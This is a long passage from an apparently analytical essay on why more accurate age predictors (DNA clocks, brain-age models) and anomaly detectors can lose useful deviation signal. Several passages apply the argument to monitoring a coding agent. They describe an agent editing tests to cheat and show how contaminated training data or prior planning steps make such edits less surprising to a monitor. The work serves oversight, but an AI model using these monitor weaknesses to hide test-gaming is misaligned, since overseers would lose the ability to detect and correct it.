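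Still, standard blood counts group all lymphocytes together, so adjusting for them can't correct for a shift from naive T cells, which have not yet met their target, to activated or memory T cells, which have. People tend to have fewer naive cells and more activated ones as they age. Jonkman, Dekkers and colleagues (2022), in *Functional genomics analysis identifies T and NK cell activation*, found that four clocks, including Zhang's, predicted ages up to 40 years lower for naive cells than for activated cells from the same donor. *Variations in Innate Immune Cell Subtypes Correlate with Epigenetic Clocks* analysed 15 blood cohorts and found that people with positive residuals on Horvath's clock tended to have more memory CD8+ T cells and fewer naive CD4+ ones.

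The two explanations therefore partly overlap. A shift from naive to activated T cells is a change in cell composition, and it is also a well-known part of immune ageing. Researchers studying whether individual cells are deteriorating would treat the shift as a confounder, but it would be part of the deviation signal for anyone trying to predict deaths. A model trained to minimise age error will tend to give it less weight.

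### What a very accurate clock measures

If the best clocks no longer rely much on health or cell composition, they must be predicting age from something else. *Quantifying the stochastic component of epigenetic aging* (Tong, Dwaraka and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this could be mostly random change. Methylation patterns accumulate small errors over the years. Each error is unpredictable, but the total over many sites and cells rises steadily, so it can be used to estimate elapsed time.

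Tong and colleagues tested this idea on the sites used in existing clocks:

1. They estimated the direction and size of the age-related change at each site by comparing young and old samples of monocytes, a single type of white blood cell. Using one cell type kept changes in the cell mixture out of the estimates.
2. They simulated artificial people whose sites drifted at random in the estimated directions.
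3. They trained a new clock on the artificial people and used it to predict the ages of real ones.
4. They divided the share of age variation that this clock explained by the share that the original clock explained.

The ratio was about 90% for Zhang's clock and between 66% and 75% for Horvath's. It was 63% for PhenoAge, a clock trained on a measure of health as well as age. In this comparison, random drift could account for a larger share of the performance of clocks that predicted age more accurately.

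Tong and colleagues also found that the random-drift versions lost some of the associations that make residuals interesting. For example, men tended to have more positive residuals than women on Horvath's clock, but not on its random-drift version. If random errors build up at much the same rate in healthy and unhealthy people, the sites that record them are nearly proxy-only features, and adding more of them should weaken the signal, as the algebra predicts. The simulation shows only that random drift would be enough to produce an accurate clock, and Tong and colleagues accept that some unknown orderly process could produce the same patterns.

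### Later tests of accurate clocks

Mendy and Mersha also tested Zhang's clock. Its hazard ratio was 1.19 per five years, higher than Horvath's or Hannum's, but the 95% interval ran from 0.92 to 1.53. Comparing the clocks per five years is again misleading, because few people can have had a residual that large on Zhang's clock. The standard error of its average predicted age was 0.12 years, compared with 0.34 for average actual age, which suggests that its predictions were only about a third as spread out as the true ages. The published results imply a z-statistic of about 1.3 for Zhang's clock, 2.2 for Horvath's and 2.8 for Hannum's. This fits a partial loss of signal, but is also consistent with no association at all.

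The same study shows why preferring inaccurate clocks would be a mistake. Its least accurate clock used only three methylation sites. That clock's predictions correlated with age at 0.60, and its residual did not predict mortality. Hannum's clock and a later clock for skin and blood were equally accurate by this measure, both at 0.88, but only the residual from Hannum's clock predicted mortality.

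*An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* (Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast among 18,859 participants in the Generation Scotland study, 842 of whom died within ten years. With the effects of age and estimated cell proportions removed, the residuals of Horvath's and Hannum's clocks were still significantly associated with mortality, but the skin-and-blood clock's residual was not. The cell proportions were estimated from the methylation data and may miss some differences that laboratory counts would detect, but the result is another reason to doubt that cell composition fully explains the contrast.

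The best evidence that an accurate clock can keep some signal comes from the same Scottish study. In *Enhancing the performance and interpretability of epigenetic clocks*, Patel, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built an age clock with a median error of 2.07 years in a validation cohort, compared with 2.82 years for the skin-and-blood clock. They had removed sites that varied a lot among people of the same age, which might be expected to remove signs of ill health. They tested the clock on 18,858 people, of whom 1,517 had died. Its hazard ratio for death was 1.07 per standard deviation, a small but clearly significant effect (p = 0.0006). The less accurate skin-and-blood clock had a ratio of 1.05, so the gain in accuracy brought no visible loss of signal here. Two clocks trained with health outcomes had much higher ratios in the same people, 1.32 and 1.59.

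Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed a hazard ratio as small as 1.07 per standard deviation. They acknowledge that their negative result might reflect low statistical power, since they had only two cohorts. By the usual formula, a study needs about 1,700 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting an association that small, and the two Lothian cohorts had 600 in total. For the best elastic net clock, the confidence intervals per standard deviation run from about 0.93 to 1.19 in the 1921 cohort and from 0.86 to 1.17 in the 1936 cohort, and both include 1.07. The claim that accurate clocks have no association with mortality is therefore too strong, and the evidence fits better with a weak association that small studies cannot detect.

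### Two targets, two predictors

Bernabeu and colleagues built one predictor for chronological age and another for mortality. They tested the age predictor and earlier clocks on 2,711 blood samples from outside the training data. Its root-mean-square error was 3.04 years, compared with 5.54 for Zhang's clock, 5.08 for Hannum's and 9.1 for Horvath's.

Zhang's clock did slightly worse than Hannum's on this measure, although its predictions correlated better with age (0.95 against 0.88). A clock can have a large average error because it adds the same few years to everyone, for instance when laboratories process samples differently. Adjusting for age removes this constant error, so the error doesn't affect the residual's association with health. Within one sample, correlation with age is therefore a better guide than average error to how much a clock's age-adjusted residuals have shrunk.

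Bernabeu and colleagues' mortality predictor had hazard ratios per standard deviation of 1.44 in the 1921 Lothian cohort and 1.73 in the 1936 cohort, compared with about 1.06 and 1.00 for Zhang's best elastic net clock. Bernabeu and colleagues had longer follow-up and so more deaths to analyse, but that would mainly narrow the confidence intervals and is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The participants' blood therefore still contained information about mortality that was missing from the accurate clock's residuals.

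Bernabeu and colleagues also tested each methylation site for associations with age and with mortality. They found 99,832 sites linearly associated with age but only 1,182 associated with mortality. Earlier research had linked 49 of the 50 sites most strongly associated with mortality to smoking. Smoking shortens lives, but the methylation changes it leaves in the blood are poor predictors of age.

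## The dispute over loosely fitted brain-age models

Researchers who estimate age from brain scans face the same problem as the builders of DNA clocks. In 2020 one group proposed solving it by using a model that predicts age less accurately, which started a dispute that is still going on.

Researchers usually train brain-age models on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of healthy people. They then apply the models to patients and, after the standard correction for age, check whether the patients' brain-age gaps are larger than those of healthy people.

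*Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (Sihag, Mateos and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a model that learned to predict age from the thickness of the cerebral cortex in 611 healthy people. In a separate sample, the corrected gap averaged zero in healthy people, 1.2 years in people with mild cognitive impairment (a decline that often precedes Alzheimer's disease) and 4.7 years in people with Alzheimer's. The published averages and spreads give a Cohen's d of about 0.4 for mild cognitive impairment and 1.4 for Alzheimer's. The gap can therefore be a strong signal, but Sihag and colleagues point out that no theory connects a model's accuracy in predicting age with the clinical usefulness of its gaps.

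### Three snapshots of one network

Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2020), in *MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan*, trained a neural network called DeepBrainNet on scans of 11,729 healthy people aged 3 to 95. Such a network passes over its training data many times and usually becomes more accurate with each pass, or epoch. They saved the network after every epoch and compared a loose, a moderate and a tight version, which had mean absolute errors on the training scans of 7.65, 5.92 and 3.70 years respectively.

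They applied all three versions to 353 people with Alzheimer's disease, 833 with mild cognitive impairment, 387 with schizophrenia and 204 with major depression, and to healthy controls for each group. The moderate version separated patients from controls best in all four conditions, but the differences between the versions were statistically significant only for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment.

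Bashyam and colleagues explain the result by the brain features each model relies on. Many apparently healthy volunteers have hidden damage, such as deposits of amyloid protein, that makes some features less reliable guides to age. A tight fit therefore pushes the model towards features that only age affects. They think a loose model also fails, but because it might estimate age roughly from something as simple as the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain, and miss the subtler effects of disease.

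Overfitting doesn't seem to be the explanation. A network that had memorised its training scans would produce erratic gaps for new people, but the tight version doesn't seem to have memorised much, because its training error is almost identical to the 3.70 years the network achieved in cross-validation, on scans it had not trained on.

The statistics are a bigger concern. As the paper describes it, the test for differences between versions compares gaps in years, which has the same drawback as comparing clocks by their hazard ratios per five years. The moderate version also had the highest Cohen's d in every condition, but these are only four results from three snapshots of a network. They are also not independent, because the Alzheimer's and mild-impairment groups came from the same study and shared its controls. Depression was hardly a test, because the network that Bashyam and colleagues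 trained directly to recognise the depressed patients from their scans never converged.

### The case for modelling uncertainty instead

Hahn, Fisch and colleagues (2021) objected in the journal that had published the study, in *From “Loose Fitting” to High-Performance, Uncertainty-Aware Brain-Age Modelling*. Their objection concerns what a brain-age model is for. In normative modelling, researchers work out how a measurement varies among healthy people of a given age, then ask how unusual a particular person is. If the model describes healthy ageing badly, a large gap may reflect the model's failure rather than anything about the person's brain. A reviewer made a similar point in comments published with *The (Limited?) Utility of Brain Age as a Biomarker*, an earlier version of the study of fluid cognition discussed below. The reviewer said that researchers deliberately train on healthy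 people so that the model can serve as a norm.

Bashyam, Shou and Davatzikos (2020) answered with a *Reply* in the same journal. The letter and the reply have consecutive identifiers, although databases list them under different years. The exchange did not settle the dispute, and both sides' ideas reappear in later work.

Hahn, Ernsting and colleagues (2022) developed the alternative in full in *An uncertainty-aware, shareable, and transparent neural network architecture for brain-age modeling*. Their network predicts a range of plausible ages for each person. The range is wide if healthy people with similar scans differ a lot in age, or if the training data contained few similar scans. The researchers divide each person's gap by the standard deviation of that range, so a six-year gap counts for much more when the range is narrow than when it is wide.

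The network learned from 10,691 scans from the German National Cohort. On scans from recruitment centres left out of its training, its median error was 2.94 years, compared with 3.05 to 4.25 for five commonly used methods. Hahn and colleagues then tested the adjustment on body mass index and depression. Unadjusted gaps were significantly associated with body mass index, but the association disappeared after the adjustment. Unadjusted gaps did not differ significantly between 1,541 people with major depression and 1,612 people from the general population (p = 0.20), but adjusted gaps did (p = 0.018).

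Hahn and colleagues report that the adjustment raised the effect size for depression by 247%, but the share of variance explained rose only from about 0.05% to 0.18%, roughly a change in Cohen's d from 0.05 to 0.08. Even the larger effect is too weak to identify individual patients.

Uncertainty adjustment also solves a different problem from the one Bashyam and colleagues raised. It discounts gaps that are large because the prediction was uncertain, but it does not change which features the model uses. In the two-input model from earlier, everyone of the same age has the same uncertainty, so dividing by it would leave their ranking unchanged and recover none of the signal that the proxy-only feature displaced. Hahn and colleagues tried the adjustment on one network and did not vary how tightly it fitted, so we can't tell from their results whether a looser network with the same adjustment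 would have done better or worse. Their criticism of unadjusted gaps is still sound, especially for a network stopped early in training.

### Accuracy and usefulness across many models

If tight fitting generally destroyed the signal, the most accurate models in the literature should be the least useful. Jirsaraie, Gorelik and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies*, looked for this pattern in ten studies covering 55 models and 13 traits or conditions. Each study had compared several models built from different types of scan. The reviewers measured each model's usefulness by the strength of the correlation between its gaps and the trait or condition, ignoring the sign.

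Jirsaraie and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and usefulness (β = −0.02, p = 0.73). In one of the ten studies, which looked at measures such as blood pressure and stroke risk, the more accurate models were less useful (β = −0.54, p = 0.04). None of the other nine showed a significant trend. They nevertheless write that the most accurate models tend not to be the most useful. That may be true, since the best model on one measure will often not be the best on another, but a coefficient of −0.02 does not support a trade-off between accuracy and usefulness.

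It doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant either. To make the studies comparable, the reviewers rescaled the errors so that the most accurate model in each study scored 1 and the least accurate 0. A study whose models' errors differed by a month therefore counted as much as one whose models' errors differed by five years. The average also hides differences between conditions. Models that combined several types of scan were the most accurate and produced some of the largest effects for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. For most other traits, models that used only functional MRI, which measures brain activity, did better even though they predicted age poorly.

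We would expect this mixture from the two-input model, because adding another type of scan can either reduce noise or add a proxy-only feature. An average over both cases could easily be near zero.

*Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition* tests 26 brain-age models on the same 504 adults, aged 36 to 100. Chronological age alone explained about 32% of the variation in their fluid cognition. Adding brain age explained at most another 1.6%, whichever model and version of the brain-age gap the researchers used.

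The most accurate of the 26 models explained 78% of the variation in age, but its brain age added less than 0.5 percentage points to the explained variation in cognition, which was not significant. A model based on brain activity during part of a face-and-name memory task explained only 20% of the variation in age, yet it added up to 1.35 points, which was significant. The difference between the two additions could easily be chance, because they correspond to partial correlations of about 0.08 and 0.14, each with a standard error of about 0.045. It is therefore weak evidence that the less accurate model is more useful for cognition.

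The scans did contain more information about cognition. When the researchers trained models to predict fluid cognition directly, their predictions explained up to about 11% more of the variation than chronological age and brain age did together. However, the participants were largely healthy, and the researchers warn that the findings may not apply to studies that compare patients with controls.

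### Penalising a model past its best accuracy

Schulz and colleagues returned to comparing patients with controls, using a much larger sample of 46,381 UK Biobank participants. They trained three types of model on 27,538 people who had no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis recorded before or after the scan. The simplest was ridge regression, a linear method with about 1,400 weights. The other two were a transformer with 10.1 million parameters and a convolutional network with 46.2 million.

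They then calculated Cohen's d for the corrected gap in six conditions: alcohol dependency, bipolar disorder, depression, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and sleep disorders. They did the same for fluid intelligence, recent severe stress and social support. Each group had controls matched on age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic ancestry. Ridge regression predicted age least accurately of the three but produced the largest effect sizes.

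They also varied the training of the two neural networks. For depression, the largest patient group, effect sizes fell when a network had more training data or trained for longer. Among networks that differed only in their random starting values, those that predicted age better were worse at separating depressed people from controls. Most of the other conditions showed similar patterns. The result for training data resembles what Zhang and colleagues found when they trained DNA clocks on more and more people.

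The most direct experiment used only ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights. A larger α shrinks the weights. Analysts normally choose the α that best predicts for new people. Schulz and colleagues deliberately used a much larger α, a practice they call over-regularization.

Age predictions were most accurate at a penalty (α) of around 1,000. As α rose further, both the age error and the effect size grew in every condition. The effect size often peaked at an intermediate α and then fell. An α of around 100,000 gave the best separation for most conditions.

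The two-input model shows how a penalty can do this. Let a stand for α divided by the number of people in the training data. Ridge regression then gives X1, the input that contains the hidden deviation D, this share of the total weight:

(v2 + a)/(v1 + v2 + 2a)

The penalty has the same effect as adding equal noise to both inputs, so the difference in their reliability matters less. With the earlier values (v1 = 25 and v2 = 14.06) and no penalty, X1's share and the corrected residual's correlation with D are both 0.36. When a is 50, the share is 0.46 and the correlation is 0.45. As the penalty grows further, they approach 0.5 and 0.48. The penalty also shrinks predictions further towards the average age, which raises the error until the age correction removes this shrinkage.

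In this example a heavier penalty always helps, so there is no peak. A peak can appear when one input cancels noise in another. In the earlier example, where X2 picked up a shared disturbance twice as strongly as X1, the best predictor gave X2 a negative weight, and its residual correlated 0.8 with D. A very heavy penalty would make the two weights almost equal and reduce the correlation to 0.24. Brain scans presumably contain inputs of both kinds, so a moderate penalty could work better than either a light or a very heavy one.

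Schulz and colleagues also examined which measurements the ridge models used. With the penalty that gave the most accurate age predictions, the most important features included the volume of the pons (part of the brainstem) and the contrast between grey and white matter in one region of the parietal lobe. With the heavier penalty, the models relied more on whole-brain measures, especially total grey matter volume. They suggest that this helps because many brain disorders cause widespread changes.

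This is hard to reconcile with the explanation from Bashyam and colleagues, who expected crude measures such as ventricle size to miss the effects of disease. Schulz and colleagues found that models that relied on crude measures detected disease better. Both groups think some loss of accuracy can help, but they explain the benefit differently.

### A constrained model and an undertrained one

Schulz and colleagues argue that the objection to loose fitting does not apply to their method. Some of an undertrained network's internal features may still be partly random, so if it detects disease well, this may be luck. An over-regularized ridge model is fully trained and has learned how the brain changes with age, but the penalty limits how many features it can use and how it can combine them. The effect size also changed systematically with the penalty, which would be surprising if random features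 were responsible.

The distinction matters in practice because another laboratory can reproduce a ridge regression, which has exactly one solution for a given α and set of training data. A network saved halfway through training also depends on its starting values and on the order of the scans in training. In theory, the two methods are more alike, since stopping a linear model early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty if the model is trained in small steps from weights of zero.

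The distinction does not fully answer the objection either. A constrained model still predicts healthy people's ages less accurately than it could, so anyone who judges a norm by its accuracy will still object. Schulz and colleagues' better reply is that accuracy is the wrong test. Training on age gives little weight to the measurements that vary most between people of the same age, so a more accurate model need not describe healthy variation any better. *Reconsidering Brain Age*, a 2026 preprint, extends this criticism to the speed of ageing, which can only be measured with features that change differently from person to person.

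That criticism could also apply to over-regularized models. Total grey matter volume differs between people from early in life, so a model that relies on it may overestimate the brain age of someone whose brain has always been small. *Reconsidering Brain Age* uses birth weight to test for this error. Birth weight can't change with age, so if it is associated with the brain-age gap, the gap reflects lifelong differences. The gap might still be useful to a doctor who only wants to know whether a patient resembles other patients, but it would no longer measure ageing.

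### How far the confounds weaken the result

The comparison between the three types of model is the weakest part of the evidence from Schulz and colleagues. The ridge model used 1,425 ready-made measurements, such as regional volumes and cortical thickness, while the two neural networks used almost unprocessed images. The ridge model's advantage could therefore come from its inputs rather than its simplicity or lower accuracy. *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?* (Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that deep-learning architectures attend to different aspects of brain ageing. That makes the comparison between the two neural networks easier to trust, but not the comparison of either with ridge regression.

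The other experiments do not have this flaw. More data and longer training weakened the signal within a single architecture with the same inputs, and the penalty experiment changed only α.

In that experiment, the researchers chose the best penalty by comparing effect sizes, and the highest point on a noisy curve is usually somewhat too high. With 95 Parkinson's patients, Cohen's d has a standard error of at least 0.15. The published uncertainties mostly describe variation between training sets, so they leave out the effect of having so few patients. Choosing α on one group of patients and measuring the effect on another would give a fair estimate of the gain. Chance is less likely to explain the steady rise before the peak, which appeared in every condition.

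Choosing α this way also requires data on patients, and not needing such data is one of the attractions of the brain-age gap. The best penalty differed between conditions, so an analyst who doesn't know which disease to look for cannot tune the penalty to it. Schulz and colleagues cut the training set to 5,000 people for this experiment to make the effects of both too much and too little penalty easy to see. The gain might differ with all 27,538.

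The choice of conditions also matters. Fluid intelligence behaved differently from the diseases, and Schulz and colleagues don't know why. They did not include Alzheimer's disease, which gave Bashyam and colleagues one of their two significant results. In the review by Jirsaraie and colleagues, models for Alzheimer's did better with more features.

### Cases in which better accuracy helped

*Federated Learning for MRI-based BrainAGE* (Roca, Tommasi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample. Roca and colleagues used scans of 1,674 stroke patients from 16 hospitals and trained four types of model in three ways: on pooled data from all the hospitals, on all the hospitals' data without moving scans between hospitals, and on data from one hospital only. The models trained on pooled data predicted age most accurately, and those trained on one hospital's data least accurately. More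 accurate models tended to produce gaps more informative about the patients' health and recovery, although they add that accuracy was neither sufficient nor necessary for this.

Scanner differences may explain why accuracy helped here. When a model is trained at one hospital, the quirks of another hospital's scanner can distort its age estimates. Training on scans from many hospitals can prevent this, which would be like removing the noise from X1 in the two-input model. However, this study trained its models on patients instead of healthy people, so it does not test the usual design.

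*UK Biobank MRI data can power the development of generalizable brain clocks* (Capó, Vitali and colleagues, 2025) reports models with age errors of less than a year in samples from outside the training data, and an AUC of up to 0.90 for distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people. The errors were calculated from age-adjusted predictions, so much of the apparent accuracy may come from the inflation that de Lange and colleagues described. The AUC is high, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 1.8 if the scores are normally distributed, and shows that a model its builders consider highly accurate can detect dementia well. But 0.90 was the best result from a broad range of models, so it doesn't show whether models that predicted age less accurately were worse at detecting dementia.

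Results for brain waves are less encouraging. *NeuroAtlas* (2026) tested 26 models on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, including foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of recordings and then adapted to specific tasks. Several of them predicted age well on some datasets, but the resulting gaps were of limited use for telling people with cognitive impairment from healthy people of the same age. *NeuroAtlas* describes the link between accurate age prediction and a useful gap as still debatable.

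Some researchers combine ideas from both camps. *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* (2026) uses a network that its designers kept simple because they feared that a more powerful one would make overconfident predictions. The network also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction for each person, as Hahn and colleagues recommend.

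## Predicting the behaviour instead of the proxy

An ageing clock uses measurements of the body to predict a person's age, which is already on record. A paediatrician's growth chart works in the opposite direction. It uses a child's recorded age and sex to give the range of heights to expect, and a child far outside that range gets a closer look. This is normative modelling, which came up in the dispute over loosely fitted brain-age models. Marquand, Kia and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing mental disorders as deviations from normative functioning*, describe brain-age models as normative models with the mapping reversed.

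### Two directions of prediction

*Individual differences v. the average patient*, a typical example, trained a model on healthy adults to predict the volume of grey and white matter at each point in the brain from age and sex. It then compared these predictions with the true volumes in adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and divided each difference by the model's uncertainty at that point to map where each patient's brain is unusual.

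Much of anomaly detection in computer science takes this approach. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation with a low probability under normal behaviour. What is normal can depend on the context. One of the paper's examples is an Apple share price of one dollar, which might have been normal before 1997 but would have been an anomaly in 2021.

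In the coding-agent example, a model would predict the agent's commands from the task (or, in some detectors, a language model's internal activations), and the overseer would flag commands to which the model assigned a very low probability. This would replace the overseer's prediction of the test result from the transcript.

### Why a better fit leaves the deviation in place

In the two-input model, the blood marker X1 equals C + D + e1. A normative model predicts X1 from chronological age C. Since D and e1 average zero at every age, the typical value of X1 at age C is C. In this section the residual is observation minus prediction, so a perfect estimate of the typical value leaves a residual of D + e1, which correlates 0.6 with D, as before.

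Suppose the analyst has data on too few people, so the estimate of the typical X1 is off by a random amount at each age, with a standard deviation of three years. The typical error is then √34, or 5.8 years, and the correlation with D is 0.51. With enough data, the error falls to 5 years and the correlation rises to 0.6. Age contains no information about D or e1, so more data cannot reduce the error below 5 years, and a better estimate of the typical X1 can only raise the correlation with D.

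If ages range widely and X1 is the only marker, a clock and a normative model give the same residual. They differ once the analyst adds X2, the proxy-only feature. The clock shifts weight to X2 and loses signal. The normative model gives X2 a separate residual, e2, and leaves the residual of X1 unchanged.

The analyst can still lose signal later by adding the residuals into one score. Dividing each residual by its standard deviation and summing the results lowers the correlation with D from 0.6 to 0.42, and every further uninformative measurement lowers it again. Keeping the residuals separate avoids this and shows which measurements are unusual. Marquand and colleagues point out that two people can have the same brain-age gap because of different abnormalities.

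The context must not contain the deviation either, because the model would then remove it from the residual, as the clock did when it had a direct measure of D. Similarly, if a model predicts each of an agent's commands from all the earlier ones, an edit to the tests is no longer surprising once the agent has written down a plan to make it. An overseer who adds up the surprise over the whole run would still count the plan, but one who looks only at the edit would miss the deviation.

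Leenings, Winter and colleagues compared the two directions on the same brain scans in *Contextualizing biological heterogeneity in brain structural normativity assessments across the aging continuum* (2026). They trained both kinds of model on 29,883 people from the German National Cohort and tested them on people from other studies. Their normative score counted how many of a person's brain volumes were extreme for someone of that age and sex. The table gives the share of variance each score explained when separating patients from healthy controls, after adjusting for age, sex and scanner.

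| Condition | Normative score | Brain-age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 22% | 8% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 17% | 24% |

Neither direction was better overall. The comparison used only five whole-brain volumes, the brain-age model had a mean absolute error of 5.4 years, and the normative score was the best of four that the researchers tried. A count of extreme values also ignores small shifts, which may be why it did so badly on mild impairment. A third method, which Leenings and colleagues developed themselves, did best on all three conditions. It is closer to a normative model than to a clock, because it measures how common a person's combination of volumes is at each age, then how common that pattern across ages is among people of the same age and sex.

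### When the reference data contain misbehaviour

The quality of a normative model depends on how accurately it represents normal behaviour. Marquand and colleagues note that psychiatric researchers often fit these models to samples of the general population, which include people with disorders. The share of patients is usually much higher if researchers fit the model to everyone in a study that deliberately recruited patients.

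Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe contaminated data as a mixture. Write p0 for the probability of an act under normal behaviour, p1 for its probability under misbehaviour, and ε for the share of misbehaviour in the training data. A model that fits these data perfectly learns

pε = (1 − ε)p0 + εp1

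An act's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Suppose editing the test file has a probability of one in a million under normal behaviour and one in a hundred under misbehaviour. With clean training data, the edit's surprise is 13.8 nats. If misbehaviour makes up 1% of the training data, the model assigns the edit a probability of about one in 10,000, and its surprise falls to 9.2 nats.

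Contamination reduces the surprise of some acts more than others, so the overseer cannot correct for it simply by lowering the threshold for an alarm. For example, a harmless but rarely used command with a probability of one in 100,000 under both kinds of behaviour is just as surprising after contamination as before.

| Misbehaviour in training data | Surprise of the test edit (nats) | Surprise of the harmless oddity (nats) |
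|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.01% | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 11.5 |

At 1% contamination the harmless command looks more suspicious than the cheating, so any threshold low enough to catch the cheating also produces a false alarm. The contamination has therefore removed signal as well as shrinking the residual. A better fit does harm here, because a more accurate model of the same data would learn the rare pattern and assign the edit a higher probability, while a crude model might never learn it and would still assign the edit a low one.

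Experiments show the same kind of damage. *ContraLog (2026)* tested a detector on computer logs after labelling some abnormal sequences as normal in the training data. Contamination of up to 2% did moderate harm, but at 5% the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, dropped to 62%. *IMPACT (2026)* contaminated time-series data at rates from 2% to 10% and found that competing detectors got steadily worse. They missed anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones, as the mixture formula predicts.

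These rates are not extreme. Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 benchmark datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%. In practice the share is usually unknown.

### When a model can reconstruct everything

Many detectors use reconstruction error rather than estimated probabilities. They compress each observation, reconstruct it from the compressed version and treat a large error as a warning sign. The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. It compresses an observation by keeping only its position along the first few directions, or components.

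If we apply PCA to X1 and X2 over a wide age range, the first component runs almost exactly along the line X1 = X2, because both inputs follow age. Keeping only this component moves each person to the nearest point on the line. The size of the error is then proportional to the size of X1 − X2, which equals D + e1 − e2 and correlates 0.48 with D. Keeping both components reconstructs everyone perfectly, so the error is zero for both sick and healthy people.

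Keeping one component does not make the detector safe. A person whose markers both read 200 years would be almost exactly on the line and so have practically no error, although nobody has ever lived that long.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that PCA always has this weakness. For any distance, there is a point further than that from all the training data that PCA reconstructs with zero error. To find one, they start at the edge of the compressed training data and move outwards along the components that PCA has kept, which adds distance but no error.

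They extend the proof to autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input through a narrow middle layer and reconstruct it. A fully trained autoencoder with only linear layers keeps the same directions as PCA, so the same proof applies. Most modern networks use non-linear units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For these networks, Bouman and Heskes prove the weakness only on a simple dataset whose points all lie on a diagonal line. They argue that the weakness is more general, because no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network can behave like a linear one there.

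They also looked for the weakness in image networks. They trained an autoencoder with a middle layer of two numbers on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for pairs that gave a low reconstruction error but lay away from the training digits. One such pair produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for the real digits.

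Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so the results show that blind spots exist but not how often real anomalies fall into them. The blind spots did not appear in every network, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One area of low error contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, had already suggested that reconstruction error worked well in earlier studies only because the anomalies happened to fall outside such areas.

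### Why accuracy on normal data reveals neither problem

Testing the model on normal data that it was not trained on barely detects contamination. The mixture formula implies that pε is never less than (1 − ε)p0. On normal data, the contaminated model's average surprise can therefore exceed that of a perfect model by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.01 nats at 1% contamination. The same contamination lowers the surprise of the test edit by 4.6 nats. If the test data come from the same contaminated source, the contaminated model scores better than a perfect model of normal data, because it describes the source exactly.

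Checking a reconstruction model on normal test data can be misleading. Each component added to PCA lowers the error on that data or leaves it unchanged, so the model that reconstructs everything, anomalies included, gets the best score. The check also can't reveal blind spots far from the training data, because normal test cases fall in the same regions as normal training cases. Bouman and Heskes conclude that without known anomalies nobody can accurately judge whether a network will fail on future data.

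### Two earlier warnings about better models

Unlike an autoencoder, a model that assigns probabilities has the advantage that it can't rate everything as likely, because its probabilities must add up to one. But in 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models, which learn a probability distribution from examples, can give high likelihoods to data of a completely different kind from those examples. Bouman and Heskes compare the blind spots they describe in autoencoders to this result.

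Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose an observation consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The most likely observation has every measurement exactly at the average. A typical observation has about 500 nats more surprise, because a thousand small departures from the average add up. An anomaly with readings all very close to average would therefore seem more normal than typical real observations. A detector can guard against this by also flagging unusually low surprise.

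Another explanation is that the models respond to superficial features. Ruff and colleagues note that a dog can be closer to some cats, pixel by pixel, than those cats are to cats of other breeds. In 2021 Havtorn and colleagues proposed that normal and foreign images share many such low-level features. Some designs try to detect foreign cases by checking whether an observation's compressed version lies in a sparsely populated area. Bouman and Heskes found that this does not always work, because the compressed versions of anomalies can also lie close to those of normal data.

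The other warning came from detectors of machine-written text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 language models as detectors on text from 15 others. Each detector compared the log probability of a passage with the average log probability of slightly altered versions. A large drop suggests that a machine wrote the original, because language models tend to produce wording that is more probable than close alternatives. These detectors therefore flag text that fits the model unusually well.

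On text from ChatGPT, a detector with 125 million parameters had an AUC of 0.81, while one from the same family with 6.7 billion parameters had an AUC of only 0.58. Partly trained models also did better than fully trained ones. The larger model fitted human writing better, so it no longer gave machine-written text a clearly higher probability than human writing. Bashyam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their brain-age network for longer.

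Later studies have found the opposite. *Variation is the Key (2026)* describes a detector that compares a text with an AI model's rewrites of it. Among scoring models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, size made little difference on older benchmarks, but the larger models were clearly better on text from more recent generators. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence (2025)* reports that larger scoring models generally improved existing detectors on text from GPT-5-chat. The 2023 result was evidently not a general rule, but we can't tell why the trend reversed, because these studies used both different detection methods and newer generators.

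### Remedies and their costs

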